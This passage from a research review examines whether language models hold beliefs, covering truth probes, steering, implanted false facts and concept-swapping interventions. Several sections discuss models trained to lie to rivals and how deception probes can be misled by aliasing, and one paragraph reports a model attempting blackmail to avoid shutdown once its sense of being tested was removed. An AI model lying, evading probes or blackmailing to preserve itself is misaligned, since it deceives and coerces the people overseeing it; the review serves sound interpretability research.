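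The model was also a poor subject for the lying test. A perfect liar would have answered every statement wrongly, but this model answered "True" to 710 of the 800. If half of the statements were true, it called about 316 of the 400 true ones and 394 of the 400 false ones "True". A better experiment would remove the same features under honest and lying instructions and report the change in log-odds separately for true and false statements. For false statements, removing a pull toward honesty should make the answer "True" more likely, whereas removing a bias toward "True" should make it less likely. Counting changed answers would hardly distinguish these two effects, because the model already called nearly all the false statements "True".

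The results come from one layer of one model and varied by subject. Removing the shared features changed 24% of answers about Spanish translations and 19% about inventors, but none in two of the twelve categories. The dictionary also reproduces the activations imperfectly, so it may miss part of what the model uses.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The models in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) lie much more reliably. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play a simple game. In each round, the prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model is rewarded for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the code changes every round, so a direction that favored one letter would not produce consistent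 answers. Models from three training runs lied to rivals in every round he tested.

At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on rounds with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rounds with rivals, which means it ranked nearly every 0 above every 1. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. Someone using only the first probe to detect deception might instead conclude that the model had lost track of the truth or had come to believe its own lies.

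The first probe failed because the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same in rounds with allies. Let t be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let p be +1 or −1 in the same way for the answer the game calls for. Suppose the activation contains both, and a probe computes

αt + βp

With allies, p equals t, so the score is (α + β)t, and any probe with a positive α + β classifies every bit correctly. With rivals, p equals −t, so the score is (α − β)t. The probe then classifies every bit correctly if α is larger than β and every bit incorrectly if β is larger. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, a bit of 1 gets a score of 3 when the user is an ally and −1 when the user is a rival. Testing only on allies would never reveal the problem, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Probes fail in a similar way on negated statements, where the word "not" has the effect that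 the user's role has here.

Training on both kinds of round separates the two labels. It also makes success more informative, because no weighted sum of the expected answer and the user's role alone could recover the truth in both kinds. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the second probe had about twice as many examples. That probe also needed rounds in which the researcher knew that the model was supposed to lie. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples.

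The problem can also appear without reward training. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded prompts telling it to deceive rivals. For one prompt, he compared a probe trained on its rounds with allies to a probe trained on another prompt's rounds with allies. Both classified every held-out round with an ally correctly. When both were tested on the same rounds with rivals, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. A researcher with only the first probe would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model still represented.

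### Pushing the two directions

The directions from the two kinds of probe also had different effects when Jayabahu used them to steer. He steered only in rounds with rivals, adding multiples of each direction to the activation from which the model was about to answer. Most of these results come from a version of Gemma-2-9B that was instructed to deceive rivals instead of receiving the reward training. Without steering, this version told the truth in 42% of the rounds with rivals where the bit was 1 and always lied when it was 0, so it said "1" more often than "0".

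The direction that decoded truth better generally had less effect on the answers. At layer 32 of 42, when the bit was 1, steering along the ally-trained direction varied the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while steering along the direction trained on both kinds of round varied it only between 37% and 52%. In a reward-trained Gemma, steering along this second direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even with steering vectors longer than a typical activation vector.

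The equation above suggests a possible explanation for this result. The probe that fails on rivals gives more weight to p, the expected answer, which is closer to what the model will say, so pushing along that probe's direction may raise p directly. The probe trained on both kinds of round gives more weight to t, which the model may no longer need at that point. The similarity between the two directions at different layers partly fits this explanation. At layers 8 and 16 they were almost the same (cosine above 0.98) and had similar effects. At layer 32 their cosine had fallen to 0.60. But the difference between the directions can't explain everything, since at layer 40 they were even further apart and neither had much effect.

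Jayabahu's steering experiments can serve as half of a lying test. If the model worked out its lies from the feature at these layers, pushing the feature toward "the bit is 1" should have made the model tell a rival "0". Pushing either direction toward 1 instead made the model say "1" more often. At layer 24, strong pushes toward 1 made it say "1" in every round, and strong pushes toward 0 made it say "0" in every round, whichever direction was used and whatever the bit really was.

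Jayabahu concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish a bias toward one answer from use of the true bit, because each push was the same in every round. However, the change in a lying model, which is R − T in the notation of the lying test, was positive. R was therefore larger than T, so the pushes at these layers mostly favored an answer instead of informing the model's lie. Estimating T itself would have required the same pushes in rounds with allies, but the steering runs had only rivals.

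Timing may explain why R was larger. The ally-trained probe's reversal in the later layers suggests that the activation there already reflected the model's upcoming answer, so a push in those layers may have come after the model had used the bit. Since the bit was readable by layer 4, an informative test would apply modest pushes in the early layers and check whether the sign of the effect changes with depth. A T that was large early and small late would be good evidence that the model uses truth to construct its lie and then relies on the result.

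The experiments that removed a feature don't help settle this. After Jayabahu removed the direction from the probe trained on both kinds of round, a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly. Repeated removals brought the new probe's score close to chance at layer 32, but never down to the level he had set using shuffled labels. The model's answers didn't change, but since the bit hadn't been fully removed, this doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. Replacing the entire activation at this point changed the answers every time, but it replaced the expected answer along with the truth.

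The game also makes truth unusually easy to represent because the prompt states the bit, so a probe may read a copy of the prompt rather than the model's own conclusion. Jayabahu tested a harder version in which the model has to work out the bit. For example, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of round was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay suggests that the model computed the answer over successive layers.

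This version tests belief better, but the models lied less reliably. In three attempts, reward training failed to teach a model to lie only to rivals about a bit it had to infer. A Qwen2.5-14B instructed to do so lied to rivals 64% of the time. At layer 40 of 48, switching from a moderate push toward 0 to one toward 1 along its ally-trained direction raised the share of truthful answers from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1 and lowered it from 19% to 11% when the bit was 0. The push toward 1 again favored the answer "1". The direction trained on both kinds of round best tracked the bit the model had inferred, but it had almost no influence when Jayabahu pushed along it at this late layer, changing either share by at most about 4 percentage points with no consistent pattern.

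### Reading a word from a middle layer

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a truth probe with a method that reads words instead of truth. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, and presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood openly and asked for the truth, the model made between one and four errors. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, such as the population of London, the capital of France, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts.

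The contrast resembles the context-dependent feature in the two-coordinate example, which has little weight in casual conversation but a lot when the prompt asks for facts. But a model that gives London's population may be answering the question without taking any position on the capital of France, so going along with the presupposition is weaker evidence of a false belief than asserting it.

To find out whether the model still had the right answer available, Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced earlier that year. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step directly to an activation from a middle layer and looks at which words score highest. This assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last one. The Jacobian lens instead estimates what the remaining layers usually do to the activation. It uses a matrix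 J that records how much each number in the final activation changes when a number in the middle layer rises slightly. If u is the list of weights that the output step uses for the word "Paris", the word's score at the middle layer is

u·(Jh) = v·h, where v = Jᵀu

The vector v is therefore a direction for the word "Paris" in that layer. Moving the activation along v would tend to raise the final score for "Paris". Researchers can use the same direction to read the word from the activation or remove it.

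Of the 29 errors across all five versions, 25 had the true word among the lens's ten highest-scoring words in at least one layer from 19 to 29. Davide and Collovà call these answers suppressed. The simpler logit lens found 21 of them. A high rank does not show that the model took the claim to be true. In a question about France and London, "Paris" could rank high merely because it is associated with those words.

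They then removed the direction for the false word, such as "London", from every token in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. Two people judged the answers without knowing which direction the researchers had removed.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 | Answers that changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| True word | 0 | 12 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
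| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Truth probe | 0 | 3 |

The controls show that the corrections depended on which word's direction was removed. Removing the true word's direction disturbed many answers without correcting any. The intervention itself made three answers worse. It didn't require the Jacobian lens, since removing the logit lens's direction restored the true word in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the Jacobian lens's direction. Both figures come from an automatic count, which was more generous than the human one.

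The study is therefore good evidence that the model had the right answer available, but much weaker evidence about a truth feature. Davide and Collovà also removed the true word's direction from 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the word disappeared from 99 of the answers. In one reply, the model wrote that the Mona Lisa was the work of "an Italian artist named Italian painter". This suggests that the intervention acts on the model's ability to produce a word. If "London" and "Paris" are competing answers, blocking one makes the other more likely, whether or not the model represents either claim as true. And because the researchers also removed the false word's direction from the prompt's tokens, the model may no longer have represented the false premise at all. A useful control would leave the activations unchanged and only block the model from outputting the false word.

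### Why removing a truth signal need not restore the truth

Davide and Collovà put the most emphasis on the result that removing the truth probe's direction didn't correct any answers. They take this to show that a feature can be decodable without controlling what a model says. But removing a truth feature that a model uses shouldn't make the model more truthful.

The probe learned to distinguish prompts with a false premise from otherwise identical prompts with a true one. If the model uses this signal to detect false premises, removing it should make the model less likely to object to them, just as removing the truth coordinate in the two-coordinate example makes a popular falsehood more likely. But the model had already answered all 25 test cases incorrectly, so removing the signal could do little further harm. We would expect zero corrections if the model didn't use the feature, but also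 if it used the feature and gave it too little weight.

Removing the false word's direction takes away the falsehood itself, while removing the probe's direction takes away a sign that the prompt contains a falsehood. Because these are different kinds of intervention, the results of 11 corrections and zero corrections don't compare two truth features on the same test.

The choice of layers also put the probe at a disadvantage. Davide and Collovà removed its direction in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was only about 61%, compared with 77% on held-out prompts at layer 10, its best layer. Sadeghi and Becker's results for Llama suggest that information about truth can lose most of its influence before the late layers, so removing the direction at layer 10 might have had more effect. The probe also misclassified 4 of 20 control prompts with true premises at layer 10, and 5 in layers 19 to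 29, so its direction was an imperfect measure of truth, whether or not the model used it.

Removing the probe's direction from prompts that the model answers correctly would be more informative. Of the 116 correct answers, 96 were to prompts that contained a falsehood. If the model relies on the feature to resist false premises, removing it around layer 10 should make the model accept some of them without changing its answers to the 20 prompts with true premises. For the correctly answered prompts, Davide and Collovà report removing only the true word's direction and a random one. The 25 errors could be useful for testing the opposite intervention. If the model uses the signal that a premise is false, strengthening that signal should lead it to correct the premise.

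## Whether truth features serve prediction, reasoning and choice

Most interventions so far changed an activation and then checked how the model answered a question about the same claim. A belief should have wider effects. Someone who believes that the last train has left will say so if asked, but will also expect an empty platform, conclude that they need a taxi and advise others not to hurry. Researchers have looked for such effects in how models learn to predict text, how they use false facts they have been taught, and how they choose and reason.

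### Why predicting text could require truth

A language model's initial training rewards only good predictions of the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model would track whether a sentence it has just read is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that tracking truth helps prediction because true statements tend to occur near true ones, and false statements near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

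One test of whether falsehoods cluster used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were marked as not having happened, and two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that falsehoods cluster, because the labels reflect whether the article says an event happened, not whether the article is accurate. An accurate report that two planned strikes did not take place would count as two "false" events.

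To see how such clustering would affect a model, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. One sequence might be "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes were correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest.

Suppose a model has memorized all the facts but ignores the first pair. It can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first pair, it can give that attribute a probability near 1 when the first pair is correct and near 0 when it isn't. With a large number of possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by

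ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits

The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. The incentive to track truth is therefore small but not zero when falsehoods are rare.

The model can check by subtraction. When it processes the first subject, it adds a vector for the attribute it has memorized, and when it processes the attribute in the text, it subtracts that attribute's vector. The two vectors largely cancel if they match, but otherwise both remain and make the activation longer. Normalization, a standard step, then rescales every activation to the same length, so a mismatch shrinks everything else in the activation, including the evidence for the second attribute.

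Suppose the rest of the activation has length 2 and a mismatch adds a part of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is then about 2.83, so normalization makes the scores for the second attribute about 0.71 times what they would have been. If the right attribute would have scored 8 points above each of 500 rivals, its lead drops to about 5.7, and its probability falls from 86% to 36%. (This ignores the few attributes that the mismatch itself favors.)

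In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true. The model memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe suddenly began to distinguish true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false first pair. Neither change occurred when every training sequence was true. This fits Dretske's account of belief, since the feature came to influence the output because of what it indicated.

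The mechanism also suggests how a model could write a falsehood that its own activations mark as false. The model can't make the comparison until the attribute is already in the text, so the result can affect only what comes next. A mismatch should make further falsehoods more likely, because the model is now predicting the continuation of an unreliable text.

A reader who finds an error in an article and trusts the rest of it less is using a belief in much the same way. But the feature might represent only that the text is of an unreliable kind. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether the model also avoids drawing conclusions from the claim it has classified as false, and these sequences don't require it to draw any. The experiment also can't separate truth from consensus, because a subject's "true" attribute is the one that appears with it most often.

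Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two stages when they trained transformers with up to nine layers on short English sentences. They trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, so the results don't show whether one feature would serve several subjects.

They also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about the languages people speak. The model gave the correct language about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding three times the mean difference between true and false activations at layer 11 generally made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the direction affects prediction. But the change was made at every token, including those of the sentence the model was completing, so it may have raised the probability of the correct answer directly. Changing only the activations at the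 end of the earlier sentences would test whether the model uses its assessment of those sentences to predict the next one.

### Readability without influence during training

In the small transformer, the truth feature became readable around when it began to affect predictions. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports a different pattern for Pythia, a family of models with public copies saved at many stages of training. Xun tested six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages. Linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. Yet pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage.

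Four of the five exceptions were effects in the wrong direction, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only clear effect in the right direction was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. Xun counted an effect as clear if it was at least two standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. We would expect about two such results in 48 by chance.

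The results do not show representations becoming causal at all, despite the subtitle's claim that they become readable before they become causal. The results may not even show that the models did not use the information, since steering along a probe's weights can fail when steering along the mean difference works. The tasks also contrasted answer formats and tested resistance to distracting cues, rather than comparing true and false statements. The study is still a useful warning against treating a direction's prominence as evidence that the model uses it. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, while the effect of steering along it remained negligible.

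### False facts taught to a model

Researchers can also teach a model something false and then see how far the effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and further training on 40,000 artificial news articles, textbooks and other documents that supported the false fact.

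They tested whether the model used the fact by giving it tasks where the fact mattered but was not stated, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperature used. They tested whether the model kept affirming the fact when challenged by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to criticize a text that contained the fact, or having another model argue against the fact for four turns. They also trained probes on the model's activations.

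The researchers trained the standard probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, then counted how often it classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. They also trained a stricter, adversarial probe on implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and ordinary facts, and tested it on a subject left out of training. If this probe failed, a linear probe of this kind could not distinguish the false claim from a true one.

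Editing the weights did poorly on most tests. The results for the other two methods are more interesting because the measures sometimes disagree.

| Implanted facts | Model uses them in tasks | Model keeps them when challenged | Standard probe marks them as true | Adversarial probe detects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in a prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually | Usually |
| Documents, plausible events | Usually | Usually | Usually | Often not |
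| Documents, subtle technical falsehoods | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Documents, obvious falsehoods | Less often | Less often | Less often | Usually |

The first row shows that a standard truth probe and successful use in tasks can both indicate belief in a claim that the model soon gives up. The model may have accepted the claim only for the purpose of the conversation, as the nurse in the earlier example treats every blood sample as infected. The probe would then be detecting what is true according to the prompt. But giving up a claim under challenge doesn't prove that the model never believed it. If a single prompt is the only evidence for a claim, it's reasonable to drop the claim on hearing that it's false. Training on 40,000 documents provides much more apparent evidence, so a model trained that way may resist challenge partly because it has seen more support for the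 claim.

Resistance can also be too strong to indicate a healthy belief. Slocum and colleagues taught six false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and asked it to think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning made little difference, and the model rarely changed a view it had settled on early in its reasoning. In one case, it mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

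The subtle technical falsehoods raise the opposite problem, because the model used and defended them but the adversarial probe could usually detect them. One was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Slocum and colleagues point out that detection does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. One adversarial probe they examined relied partly on whether a claim seemed ordinary, and the artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do. A person may similarly remember a fact as surprising and still believe it.

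All five implanted facts about events after the model's training data ended escaped the adversarial probe, as did three of the five about earlier events. The later events are a weak test because the false versions were often plausible enough for the unmodified model to favor them. The comparison between behavior and this probe is also indirect, because the researchers ran the behavioral tests on the 70-billion-parameter model with one implanted fact at a time, but used an 8-billion-parameter model with 40 implanted facts for the adversarial probe.

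Sometimes the behavior itself was inconsistent. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the change affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model may have had conflicting beliefs that different prompts brought out, or it may have learned to reason as if the law were true.

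In the experiment, the standard probe usually marked implanted falsehoods as true, which answers the worry that truth probes only detect which claims are true in the world or which ones most people accept. Its readings changed with what the model had learned or been told, as a belief probe's should when a model is misinformed. However, the probe could also be tracking what the model's sources widely accept.

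It's less clear whether the feature the probe reads contributed to the behavior. Training on the documents could have changed the probe's reading and the oven code separately. To test for a connection, an experimenter would have to reverse the feature for the claim about cakes in the trained model and see whether the oven code went back to 350°F.

### Choices and stated reasons

Another way to look for beliefs is to ask which considerations explain a model's choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. For example, one drug might be more effective and the other safer, and the model had to choose the one that would lead to better results for patients over five years. The other problems concerned public policies and software.

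They fitted a regression to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here each d is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on one attribute (negative if A is worse), and each β is that attribute's weight, inferred from the choices. The "driver" of a choice is the attribute that contributes most in favor of the predicted option. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1, safety has a weight of 1.5, and β₀ is zero. If drug A is two levels better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety, and equal on the other attributes, the log-odds are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The regression then predicts A with a probability of 62%, and efficacy is the driver even though safety has the larger weight.

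The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems across four families of models, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the driver 61.0% of the time, with rates from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies.

Random guessing could produce much of the 61% agreement, because often only one or two attributes favor the chosen option. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to favor A, B or neither, and the model always chooses the option that is better on more attributes. Randomly naming an attribute that favors the chosen option would then match the driver about 59% of the time when the regression predicted the choice correctly, and about 48% of the time overall. The models' stated reasons contain some information about their choices, but probably not much more than we could get from knowing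 which option they chose.

The choices were sensitive to the goal. When Freedman and Toni replaced one drug attribute with the symmetry of the packaging, symmetry was the driver in only 1.6% of cases, and the models named it in only 0.3%. This is some evidence that models combine information with a goal, which is necessary under the strictest version of the use requirement. But the weights show what a model treats as important, not whether it takes a claim to be true. The prompt supplied every rating and gave no reason to doubt any of them.

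An experimenter could use the same design to test beliefs by adding to the prompt that the safety ratings were made up. A model that took this into account should give safety less weight in its choices, and the experimenter could then look for the activation responsible for the change. Without such an intervention, the study supports what Freedman and Toni call "superficial belief", a pattern in behavior, but does not show what produces that pattern.

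### One concept in several tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the activations and tested the same change in several tasks. They used the Jacobian lens to get directions for words. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how much of each word's direction an activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

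One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exchange changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, the exchange produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

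Exchanging intermediate words such as "spider" took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the exchange had changed the answer only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one representation could serve several purposes. They made the same replacement of the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts asking for the country's capital, language or continent, and each time the model gave the answer for China. But across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. The replacements worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

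The clearest comparison between decodability and use came from passages whose language the model had to recognize. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" over the question and compared four tasks:

| Task | "Spanish" readable beforehand | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
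| Continue the passage | Yes | The text is still in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | The model still detects an inserted French sentence |

Over eight passages, the lens found the language about equally often in all four tasks. The exchange changed the answers on almost every trial of the first two tasks and had little effect on the other two. The model must still have been using information about the language to write Spanish, but from some other part of its activations. A truth probe could similarly find a representation that controls a model's verdicts and inferences, while a different representation, which the probe doesn't read, guides the text the model writes. The difference resembles Stich's distinction between a belief that can take part in many inferences and a rule of grammar that only guides speech.

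Even for a single concept, the part that is easiest to detect may have little influence. For 90 of the prompts with an unstated step, Gurnee and colleagues found the concept's direction from average activations, without using the lens. They divided that direction into two parts, one made up of a few word directions and the other the remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed. The lens selects directions by their average effect on which words the model produces, so their importance for verbal reports is partly a result of how they were selected, but their role in unstated steps of reasoning is not.

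These experiments test concepts rather than truth. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes which animal the model is reasoning about, but not whether it takes a given claim about spiders to be true. Even in a test where the exchange reversed a choice between A and B, replacing a representation of "repeat" with one of "switch" changed the model's plan rather than its view of the facts.

Another experiment comes closer. The researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario in which it worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for nearly 30 such words and word fragments, the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of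 180 runs, compared with none before.

So the model's assessment that the situation was not real affected both what it said and what it did, as a belief should. In most runs, though, the model still refused to use blackmail, for ethical reasons. The assessment concerned one particular situation, and the researchers removed it using directions for many different words. We can't tell whether any of those directions would also mark a false claim about baking or geography.

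### One truth feature across unlike tasks

No study in the table below shows that a single truth feature guides a model across different kinds of tasks, though each has part of what would be needed to show this.

| Study | What it concerns | Change to activations | Behavior measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Truth, within one relation at a time | Yes, in Llama-3-8B | Predicting the next statement |
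| Slocum and colleagues | Particular false facts | No | Answers, code, inferences and estimates |
| Freedman and Toni | Priorities and stated reasons | No | Choices |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Particular concepts and assessments | Yes | Reports, inferences and choices |

An experimenter could test prediction, reasoning and choice together. A prompt might include a colleague's note that cakes bake best at 450°F, with no indication of whether the note is right. The experimenter would learn a truth direction from unrelated subjects, such as cities and chemistry, and use it to change the activation at the end of the note from the value typical of false statements to the value typical of true ones. This change should make the model more likely to call the note correct, set a smart oven to 450°F and predict that a bakery's ovens will wear out sooner, without changing its advice about bread.

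As in the umbrella example, changing the goal would help rule out the possibility that the intervention only makes the model more likely to output 450. A user preparing a training exercise might ask for an oven program with the wrong temperature for cakes. A model that now takes the note to be true should avoid 450°F in that program but still recommend it to someone who wants to bake a good cake.
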